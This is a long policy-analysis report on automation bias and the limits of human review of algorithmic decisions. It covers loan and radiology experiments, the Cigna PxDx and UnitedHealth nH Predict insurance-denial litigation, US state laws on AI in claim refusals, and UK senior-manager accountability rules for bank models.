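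Experiments on people solving puzzles online may exaggerate automation bias, because the participants have little reason to check the AI's advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that five of the studies that found the bias used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake. Three studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker evidence of it, and the four that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks. A loan officer might therefore do better than a crowd worker, although the radiologists and physicians were also experts on familiar tasks and still followed a good deal of bad advice.

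### Overruling for the wrong reasons

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied a situation closer to the bank's. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, they recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times, either alone or with recommendations from one of two AI systems. One system took gender and nationality into account, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The other ignored both. The researchers told the professionals who received recommendations which kind of system they came from.

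The applicants were real people who had earlier added numbers in a timed task or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

Professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either closely. Even when a system graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still affected their choices. Without it, professionals tended to favour women. The fair system removed this preference but not bias by nationality. With the discriminatory system, they discriminated against women and Italians.

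Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals often overrode the systems, but partly to suit their own preferences, so a high override rate did not protect applicants. A regulator who saw only that rate might have concluded that the review was working well.

The lending version of the discriminatory system predicted repayment correctly in 91.7% of cases in the researchers' data, compared with 84.5% for the fair version. Most professionals would have earned more by following whichever system they had. A bank that rewards officers for accurate predictions therefore gives them no reason to correct a score that is accurate but unfair. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said their role was to represent their employer's perspective, and they were not willing to challenge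 its guidelines.

### When review adds errors

Suppose the bank's system decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. Officers review all 1,000 and catch 20 of the 50 errors, but they also overturn 19 of the 950 correct decisions. The bank is left with 49 errors, 30 that the officers missed and 19 that they introduced, which is one fewer than before the review.

These officers catch 40% of errors and wrongly change 2% of correct decisions. If both rates stay the same, the value of their work depends on how accurate the system is.

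| AI errors per 1,000 cases | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 16 | 136 |
| 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 |
| 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 20 | 8 | about 20 | about 32 |
| 10 | 4 | about 20 | about 26 |

In general, if the AI's error rate is *e*, and reviewers catch a share *c* of its errors and overturn a share *f* of its correct outputs, the error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Review reduces errors only if *e* is greater than *f*/(*c* + *f*), which is about 4.8% for these officers. For yes-or-no decisions, this means review helps if more than half of the overrides are right.

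*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* covers about 3,400 head scans that doctors had ordered to look for bleeding in the brain. On their own, the AI services raised 293 false alarms and missed 45 bleeds. Radiologists who could see the AI's output raised 4 false alarms and missed 12 bleeds, cutting total errors from 338 to 16.

*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* tested a much better AI, which looked for fractures, and got a different result. Out of 1,143 cases, the AI alone got 68 wrong, and radiologists who could consult it got 76 wrong. The two disagreed in 144 cases, the sum of those errors, so the radiologists avoided all of the AI's errors but made 76 others. The two were never marked wrong on the same case, perhaps only because the researchers treated agreement as correct. When the researchers counted patients instead of fractures,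 the two were equally accurate.

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If the 20 mistakes that the loan officers catch are refusals that would ruin the applicants, and the 19 they introduce are small loans to people who default, the review is well worth having even with 49 errors. The fixed rates in the table are also a simplification, because officers may behave differently as a system improves. They may learn to leave its correct decisions alone, but they may also stop looking for the remaining mistakes.

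### Accountable for what?

Naming the person who answers for a decision is supposed to make that person more careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using students on a flight simulator. An automated aid told the students when to act, but it sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. Students who were told they would have to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors. Those who were told they would have to answer for their speed, or for keeping the aircraft on target, did not.

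The effect was less clear among professionals. In *Automation Bias*, part of the same research programme, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

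*Check the box!*, a more recent study of AI-assisted hiring, compared general information about the system with a warning that it could make errors and with a reminder that the decision was the participant's responsibility. The warning led people to check more thoroughly, but the reminder did not. The reminder was a weak form of accountability, because participants who received it did not have to justify their choices to anyone. It is roughly what employees get from a policy stating that the final decision is theirs.

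In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), the business school's account of the research, these participants were far more likely to override wrong advice, but wrong advice still made them less accurate. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, it does not show which of them mattered. Loan officers rarely get such feedback. They may learn that a borrower has defaulted, but not whether an applicant they refused would have repaid.

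Accountability can also make people defer to the machine. In a 2023 pilot on chest X-rays, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, wrong AI results led radiologists to make errors they did not make without AI. They raised fewer false alarms when they believed the hospital would delete the AI's result than when they believed it would stay in the patient's file. A plausible reason is that a record of overruling the AI looks bad if the AI was right. The loan officer would face the same pressure if her manager asked for a written reason only when she overruled a score.

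It is therefore important to specify what the reviewer will answer for. An employer who counts completed files makes reviewers accountable for speed, and the 2000 experiment gives no reason to expect that to help them catch errors. Doctors who sign insurance denials in bulk are under similar pressure. Researchers at an Indian business school are running *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, an experiment that varies accountability for the AI's errors separately from trust in the AI, but it will continue until December 2027.

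### Changes to the review itself

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice has the most consistent support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research and lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports a direct test in which 150 people in Spain judged the guilt of several defendants with the help of a supposed AI system that gave wrong assessments. They were less accurate if they saw the assessment first than if they made their own judgment first. The participants were laypeople. A bank that used this design would also lose much of the time it bought the system to save.

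The AI Act requires a second reviewer for some biometric matches, but adding one does not always reduce errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the same flight simulator. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds. Both members of a pair watched the same display, and the second also had a stack of multiplication problems to do, much as a colleague has other work. A larger number of independent reviewers may do better, though few banks will assign five officers to a loan. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI on 86 occasions, and they were right on 76 of them.

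Skitka's experiment also tested simpler measures. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect, and neither did telling students that they must check every instruction. Students taught about the two kinds of automation error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they made no fewer errors of omission. This gives some support to the AI Act's provision on awareness of automation bias, although students who knew about the bias still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. A newer set of experiments, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, also found that warnings make people less likely to absorb an AI system's bias.

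Managers could also plant known errors among the real cases to see whether reviewers notice. The nearest test is a 24-person experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in which some participants were exposed to rare failures of a diagnostic aid during training. Those participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Unlike that training, planting errors in live work would also measure each reviewer's catch rate, the number that the bank in the worked example most needs. Someone would have to remove the planted errors before any reached a customer.

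The evidence on time pressure is less clear. Shaw and Nave found that a time limit changed how well people did overall, but wrong advice lowered their accuracy with or without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that earlier findings conflict and the effect may depend on the task. More time probably helps only a reviewer who has something to check. Explanations likewise help only in some cases. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

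The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra work. If a bank's software lets reviewers confirm a refusal with one click but makes them fill in a form to reverse it, the design encourages some automation bias.

### Green's objection

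Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, drew a harsher conclusion from the earlier experiments. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He argued that the policies also cause harm, because legislatures approve algorithms they have doubts about on the grounds that a person will check the results. If the algorithm then does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, who becomes a "moral crumple zone". Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* makes a similar point about "procedural theater", review that is part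 of the workflow but too thin to protect anyone.

The best evidence that human review helps comes from settings where reviewers overrode the machine and were mostly right. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports on 32,501 chest scans at Northwell Health, an American hospital group. Over 18 months, radiologists and an AI tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs disagreed on 2.2% of the scans. Specialists reviewed every disagreement and sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of them, clearly above the half needed for the review to be worth having. Radiologists did almost equally well when dismissing an alarm and when finding a clot that the tool had missed. The tool missed 15% of the confirmed clots.

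But the specialists examined only the disagreements. If a radiologist accepted a wrong result from the tool, nobody looked at the scan again, so the study could not detect automation bias. If an officer in the worked example overturned six decisions, and five of those decisions were wrong, 83% of her overrides would be right, but she would leave 45 of the 50 errors in place. Reviewers are also not always right when they disagree with the AI. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore, the AI was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior residents.

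The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* opens with a senior bank manager in Kuala Lumpur who answers for a lending model's decisions, and uses the Northwell result to support a wider claim. Lending decisions are harder to check than scans, which weakens the comparison. A radiologist can read the whole scan without the tool, and a colleague can read it again later. A loan officer often sees little besides the score and the data behind it, and the bank may never discover which refusals were wrong because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the same difficulty for courts, since deciding whether a machine has biased a reviewer requires knowing what the right decision was. It concludes that expert testimony may be the only workable proof for now.

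The Northwell result shows that Green's claim is too broad if it covers every kind of review. It does not weaken his demand for evidence, since the hospital group had to collect some to show that its own review worked. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues for compulsory tests, though it accepts that oversight sometimes succeeds, as when child welfare workers in Britain corrected bad algorithmic advice. In an experiment by the same writers, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

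### Years of routine use

People in an experiment know someone is watching them, and they usually meet far more errors than they would at work. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, an error rate no hospital would accept in a tool. Even without AI, the setting changes how people judge. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares two readings of the same 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Radiologists flagged 34% of the mammograms during ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, while those who read them for the study, among many more cancers than usual, flagged 59%.

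A short experiment also cannot show how a reviewer behaves after seeing a thousand correct recommendations. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, draw on decades of automation research to argue that people monitor a system less as it becomes more reliable, and that training or a better interface cannot fix this. They propose designing the process so that the software cannot continue until a person has completed certain steps, such as setting the categories it uses to sort cases. This would protect procedural integrity and keep people in control of the decision standard. They have not tested whether it improves decisions, and it would not help an officer spot a single wrong score.

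Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, provide rare evidence on long-term use. They followed 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans at an American hospital system that began a staged rollout in 2019 of an AI tool for detecting lung clots. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged. The rate fell to 12% by the second year and then levelled off. The number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled over the period, and patients' death rates hardly changed.

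The radiologists may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped questioning its results. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that their data fit both explanations. The averages also hide large differences between radiologists. After five years, some still rejected half of the tool's alarms, while others accepted nearly all of them. Steady death rates are reassuring, but a few missed clots among many thousands of scans might not change those rates noticeably. To tell learning from deference, the hospital would need other radiologists to re-read a sample of the scans on which the first radiologist's reading matched the tool's.

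## Health insurance denials signed by doctors

Former employees of Cigna, a large American health insurer, say that its doctors signed denials without opening the patient's file, whereas the radiologists in the hospital studies had looked at the scans. Unlike the loan officer, the Cigna doctors formally had the authority to approve as well as refuse. They were also licensed and trained, and their names were on the letters. Patients have asked the courts whether such a signature counts as a doctor's decision, and several states have passed laws to ensure that a doctor actually makes the decision.

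### How an insurer refuses a claim

American insurers generally pay only for care that is "medically necessary". They may check this before treatment (prior authorisation), during a stay in a hospital or nursing facility, or after the bill arrives. Former executives told the news organisation ProPublica that staff typically enter the claim, a nurse screens it, and a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, reviews it. Regulators expect the medical director to examine the patient's records and the coverage policy, and to use medical expertise, before refusing coverage. The patient can then appeal to the insurer and, under many plans, to an independent reviewer.

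Processing a refusal this way can cost the insurer a few hundred dollars, so insurers have often found it cheaper to pay small bills without checking them. Software lowers that cost. Few people object when software approves a claim that clearly meets the criteria. The disputes at Cigna and UnitedHealth concern software that picks out claims for refusal and software that predicts how long a patient will need care.

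### PxDx

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna kept a list of the conditions for which it accepted particular tests and treatments. If a bill paired a test with a condition not on the list, the software marked it for refusal, and a medical director signed the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds.

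Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director refused 121,000 of them.

She also signed the letter to Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor whose own physician had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna called it medically unnecessary. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second doctor considered the case individually and still got it wrong, so a longer look at the file would not have been enough to prevent the error.

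The people who controlled the list decided far more cases than any doctor who signed the letters. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for an autonomic nervous system test that can reveal nerve damage from diabetes. In a presentation, the company estimated that adding the test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, and warned of "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. The list set the standard for decisions, but a patient who phoned the doctor named on the letter would not have reached the people who had changed it.

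### Cigna's defence

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to pay for routine screenings faster, and that nobody was denied care because the reviews took place after treatment. A former executive found it implausible that the system was meant to speed up payment, because Cigna had been paying these claims before it created the system.

After patients sued in California, Cigna gave a fuller defence in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides. It argued that medical directors see the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a refusal, and that they can work quickly because the policies already reflect current research. Cigna disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds and, in its formal answer to the complaint, denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" (Cigna,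 2025).

Part of this defence is convincing. If a policy covers a test for six conditions and the bill lists a different one, software will detect the mismatch every time, and a doctor checking the same two codes will add nothing. Software also treats identical bills the same way, which tired reviewers may not. But medical necessity often depends on facts that are not on the bill. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, automatically blocks payment for wrongly coded claims, but ProPublica notes that Medicare's system does not refuse payment on medical grounds.

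California law already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care for reasons of medical necessity. Cigna argued that PxDx complied because its doctors reviewed the claims. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He reasoned that if the allegations were true, the algorithm was refusing the claims, and doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each could not even oversee it.

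The judge has not found that Cigna broke the law, because at that stage he had to assume most of the allegations were true. He did find that three of the six patients' claims had never gone through PxDx. Courthouse News reports that he also allowed a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members, because its own terms required a medical director to evaluate the need for care. Under the same court's *Minute Order* (2026), Cigna has until 23 December 2026 to oppose the patients' request to sue on behalf of everyone affected.

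### nH Predict

The UnitedHealth case concerns a less direct use of software. The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage, private insurance that provides Medicare benefits. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, managed their care in nursing facilities after they left hospital. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with about six million earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay in the facility.

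Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs' main allegations are that the tool overrode doctors' judgment and had a 90% error rate, according to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026). Potter adds that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

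UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a process in which software never denies care. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, work with patients and facilities. They use predictions from the software, nH Predict, to plan each patient's discharge and to help set the date of the next review. Coordinators can approve more care but cannot deny it. If they cannot tell whether care is necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who applies Medicare's criteria to the patient's records without relying on nH Predict.

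Even if this account is accurate, the software could still have considerable influence. A medical director can refuse only the cases that reach her, and the prediction helps determine when a coordinator asks whether coverage should end. If naviHealth enforced the 1% target, coordinators also had a reason to refer patients who stayed longer than predicted. The director could then judge each case independently and still refuse more patients, because the prediction had led coordinators to refer more of them.

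A 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). UnitedHealthcare introduced the new reviewers and the software together, so the increase alone does not show which caused it.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. The remaining claims concern whether the company broke a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court will probably not decide whether Lokken needed more care. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company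 must also hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators, but not the tool's source code. The staff records may be the more useful evidence because they could show whether coordinators were free to ignore the tool's prediction.

The plaintiffs want compensation partly for overpaid premiums, arguing that a plan in which software replaces the promised review is worth less than they paid (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). UnitedHealth wants to rely on the "filed-rate" doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. On 1 September the court let it amend its answer and asked both sides to propose new deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). The earlier timetable had the case ready for trial in December 2027 (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*,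 2026).

### California's SB 1120

Insurers refused about a quarter of claims in California in 2024, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). The state's "Physicians Make Decisions Act", SB 1120, took effect in January 2025. AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) keeps the old rule on which professionals may refuse care and adds that they must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history "as applicable", and the patient's individual circumstances.

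Software may approve care, but it may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. It must consider the patient's own records and circumstances, and may not rely solely on data about a group of patients. Insurers must periodically review the software's performance and let regulators inspect the software. When an insurer refuses care, its letter to the treating provider must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

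The Department of Managed Health Care enforces these rules for health plans, and the Insurance Commissioner enforces them for other health insurers. Both can impose financial penalties, according to a California Assembly analysis.

The law already required a doctor's decision when Cigna's doctors were signing PxDx denials in batches, and that requirement did not stop the practice. The duty to consider individual evidence is more likely to make a difference, because a doctor who sees only two codes and a policy would struggle to show that she had considered the patient's circumstances. An insurer could still argue that clinical history is not "applicable" when the codes don't match.

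SB 1120 gives insurers five business days to decide most requests made before or during treatment, and 72 hours for urgent ones. It doesn't set a minimum time for the doctor's review or require a log of which records the doctor opened. It also doesn't apply to Californian employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan, because a federal law on employee benefits overrides state rules for them.

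### Medicare and the other states

Federal rules cover Medicare Advantage patients like Lokken. Since January 2024, they have required plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's own history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A doctor or other professional with relevant expertise must review a refusal before the plan issues it. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare added that plans may use software to predict the length of a stay but may not end coverage on the prediction alone. UnitedHealth's process, as the company describes it, would satisfy this guidance, but a hidden target for staff would be hard to detect under it.

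The agency proposed further safeguards for AI in November 2024 but left them out of its final rule in April 2025. In January 2026 it began a six-state trial in which contractors use AI to screen requests for certain services under traditional Medicare. A clinician must make each refusal, but the contractors earn a share of the money that refusals save.

Four states passed laws of their own in 2025:

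| State | In effect since | Main rule on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | September 2025 | An automated system may not make a refusal, even in part, and the insurance commissioner may audit its use at any time |
| Maryland | October 2025 | Close to California's: software may not replace the health professional's role |
| Nebraska | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for refusing care as unnecessary |
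| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on another source's recommendation |

Nebraska's rule is the easiest to satisfy with just a doctor's signature. Arizona's comes closest to prohibiting doctors from signing without using their own judgment, but a regulator would still need evidence of what the doctor did before signing. In Texas, much depends on whether software that flags a claim for denial has made the denial "in part".

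### Few appeals, many reversals

Insurers point out that patients can appeal denials, while critics say that appeals often succeed. Both arguments depend on how many patients appeal. PBS reports federal data on denials in 2021, and Potter gives figures for Medicare Advantage in 2023.

| Refusals | Share that patients appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 49 million by US insurers, 2021 | About 0.2% | Not reported | PBS |
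| 3.2 million prior authorisation requests, Medicare Advantage, 2023 | About 12% | More than 80% | Potter |
| PxDx refusals | 5%, as Cigna predicted | Not reported | ProPublica |
| nH Predict refusals, as alleged | About 0.2% | About 90% | Potter |

The alleged 90% error rate for nH Predict is the success rate of appeals. If 0.2% of refusals are appealed, as in the national data for 2021, then out of 10,000 refusals, 20 patients would appeal and 18 would win. The error rate would be 0.18% if all the other refusals were correct and 99.98% if they were all wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true rate is probably below 90%, but how far below can't be calculated from these figures. The national appeal rate also may not apply to naviHealth's patients.

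Medicare Advantage patients appealed about 384,000 refusals and won at least 307,000 times, so plans reversed nearly 10% of all their refusals. Nobody appealed or reviewed the other 2.8 million. The high success rate of appeals is a good reason to examine some of those too, although a successful appeal does not always mean that the first reviewer was careless, because the treating doctor may have sent new evidence.

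Patients have little reason to spend months contesting a bill for a few hundred dollars. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, said the insurer's incentive was to deny everything and "see which ones come back on appeal". In Medicare Advantage, a plan that upholds its own refusal on appeal must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer, but the patient still has to make the first appeal.

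### What would make the signature mean something

If PxDx had required doctors to spend at least five minutes on each refusal, 300,000 refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for two months. Cigna expected to save about $135 for each nerve test it refused. If a proper review costs a few hundred dollars, each of those refusals would have lost money, and Cigna would probably have gone back to paying for the test. An expensive review can therefore protect patients even if the doctors' judgment is no better than the software's.

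Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed PxDx, argues that manual review adds administrative expense without making medicine more efficient, and that everyone gains when insurers refuse unneeded care. Refusing to pay for useless tests can keep premiums down. But that is a gain only if the refusals are mostly correct, and neither the speed of Cigna's reviews nor the low appeal rate it expected is evidence that they are.

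A minimum review time is also easy to evade, since a doctor can leave a file open while doing something else. A record of which documents she read and why the patient's circumstances did not justify the care would be harder to fake, though software can now write plausible reasons too. The strongest check would be to have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. The regulator would then compare the results across medical directors to find careless reviewers, and across items on the insurer's list to find bad standards.

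Insurers could still approve care automatically. Medicare Advantage plans made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions in 2023 and refused about 6% of them, so most patients could benefit from faster approval. But doctors would then review only the cases that the software had not approved, and automation bias could lead them to treat those cases as already refused. An auditor could test for this by planting some cases that the software would have approved.

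## Named senior managers in British banks

American states have tried to make a doctor consider each refusal of care. Britain's financial regulators instead hold one senior person accountable for a whole area of a firm's business, whether or not anyone reviews the individual decisions in it. At the bank with the credit-scoring system, the head of lending would have to answer for how the bank refuses loans even if she had never looked at an application.

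### Accountability for a whole area

A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that top bankers had escaped blame for failures under their management by claiming ignorance or saying that decisions had been made collectively. The UK responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in March 2016. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks and insurers, runs it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat their customers.

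The regulators designate certain roles as senior management functions, including chief executive and chief risk officer. A catch-all function covers the most senior person responsible for any other area, such as lending or IT. A regulator must approve each person before she takes up the role. Approval took a median of 28 days in the winter of 2025–26, down from 62 a year earlier, according to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026).

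Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a management responsibilities map that sets out who is responsible for what across the firm. A map would not have got the refused applicant her loan, but anyone drawing it up would have noticed that no one was responsible for the lending decisions.

A senior manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that her part of the business complies with the regulators' requirements. If something goes wrong, the regulator has to prove that she did not take those steps. An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove that they did, but the government abandoned it before it took effect. The duty is therefore milder than strict liability, since a bad outcome alone does not prove a breach. The PRA also considers how long the manager had been in the role and when she could have acted.

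### Who answers for a lending model

None of these rules mentions AI. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the FCA has said it doesn't intend to write AI-specific rules and expects firms to manage the risks under existing ones. The closest thing to detailed instructions is the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023), which took effect in May 2024. It sets expectations for banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Smaller lenders may follow it voluntarily. It covers any model that informs a business decision, including AI and models bought from a supplier.

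If a bank is large enough for SS1/23 to apply and buys an AI model to score loan applicants, it enters the model in an inventory that records the model's purpose, its known limits and the names of its validators. The bank also gives the model a tier based on its importance and complexity, and the tier determines how closely the bank checks the model.

| Question | Who it is under SS1/23 |
|---|---|
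| Who owns the model? | A named model owner, accountable for its development, implementation and use |
| Who relies on the scores? | Model users in the lending department, accountable for using the model as intended and allowing for its limits |
| Who validates it? | Staff who had no part in developing the model and no stake in its approval |
| Who approves it, or a material change to it? | A committee or person that the bank has designated, after a recommendation from the validators |
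| Who answers for the whole arrangement? | The senior manager whose statement of responsibilities covers model risk |
| Who answers if the supplier's model fails? | The bank's board and senior management |

The entry on suppliers matters most for a bank that buys its scores. The bank must satisfy itself that the supplier's model has been validated to the same standard as its own models, check that the supplier's data suit its customers, and monitor the results on its own loans, and it needs enough documentation to do this. A British bank that knew as little about its scores as the lender in the SCHUFA case would struggle to show that it had validated the model.

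Under SS1/23, a bank should also test models that keep learning for material changes that build up over time, by comparing outputs from before and after the changes with actual outcomes. Otherwise a model could drift a long way through adjustments that were each too small to need approval, much as Matthias's lift did.

Change control can be weaker for simple rules than for models, however. The cut-off score that the analyst raised in the opening example is a simple rule, and for these the PRA generally expects only "sound and clearly documented management controls". A bank could therefore require a committee to approve every change to the model but let the cut-off score, which decides who gets a loan, be changed under a much looser procedure.

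SS1/23 exists mainly to keep banks safe, so banks assign models to tiers based on factors such as the money at stake, the number of customers and the effect on solvency. A model that wrongly refuses loans to a few hundred creditworthy people may rank low, because the bank can't suffer a default on a loan it didn't make. Those applicants have to rely on the FCA's separate rules about treating consumers fairly.

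### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

The clearest example of a senior manager answering for a supplier's failure comes from an IT migration that did not involve AI. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its accounts to a new platform. Its owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, had built the platform through its IT subsidiaries, together called SABIS. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had previously run one of them.

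Responsibility was assigned in advance. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) on Abarca records that he was accountable for building and carrying out the migration programme, and for the bank's relationship with SABIS. TSB's risk register also named him as the owner of the risk that migration would make its systems unstable. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers with which TSB had no direct contracts, and 11 of them provided critical or important services.

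On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident the platform would be ready. It cited confirmations from three of the four suppliers it considered critical and expected the fourth to follow. The PRA later found that these confirmations were partly statements of intention, and that all but one listed unfinished tests or tasks. Abarca didn't ask for an updated letter. He told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation could "be relied upon". The board received a 972-page memo recommending that the migration go ahead, but its papers didn't include the letter.

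Customers almost immediately had problems with online, telephone and branch banking on the new platform. The failures affected 1.9 million people, and TSB took at least eight months to resolve everything. Returning to the old platform after the migration was practically impossible. Days earlier, TSB's board had been deciding whether to give up its other option, a separate copy of the old system.

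In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, which was 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, less 30% because he settled. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. The two regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million, and the bank paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*.

The PRA faulted Abarca for relying on SABIS's assurance without finding out what supported it, even though services already running on the platform had been having problems for months. It did not expect him to test the platform himself. A head of lending who passes on a supplier's validation report without asking what the supplier tested could face the same criticism.

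Abarca had a great deal of control, so he was not a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense. He chaired the committee that oversaw delivery of the migration and had been instrumental in postponing an earlier date. *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, points out that the findings concerned Abarca's own assurance to the board. Whether a senior manager could also be liable for misconduct by subordinates remained an open question.

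### Regulators' doubts about the human in the loop

In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, questioned how much a human in the loop achieves. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that they considered checking individual outputs inadequate and thought it more important to keep someone accountable for the whole process.

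Banks had been making a similar argument. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), a review of regulatory developments, describes roundtables at which firms told the Bank of England that traditional validation "wouldn't be sustainable" as AI agents spread. AI agents plan and carry out tasks by themselves, sometimes making many decisions a minute. The firms preferred testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. The review treats this complaint as an admission by regulators, but it came from firms, which would save money if they had to do less validation.

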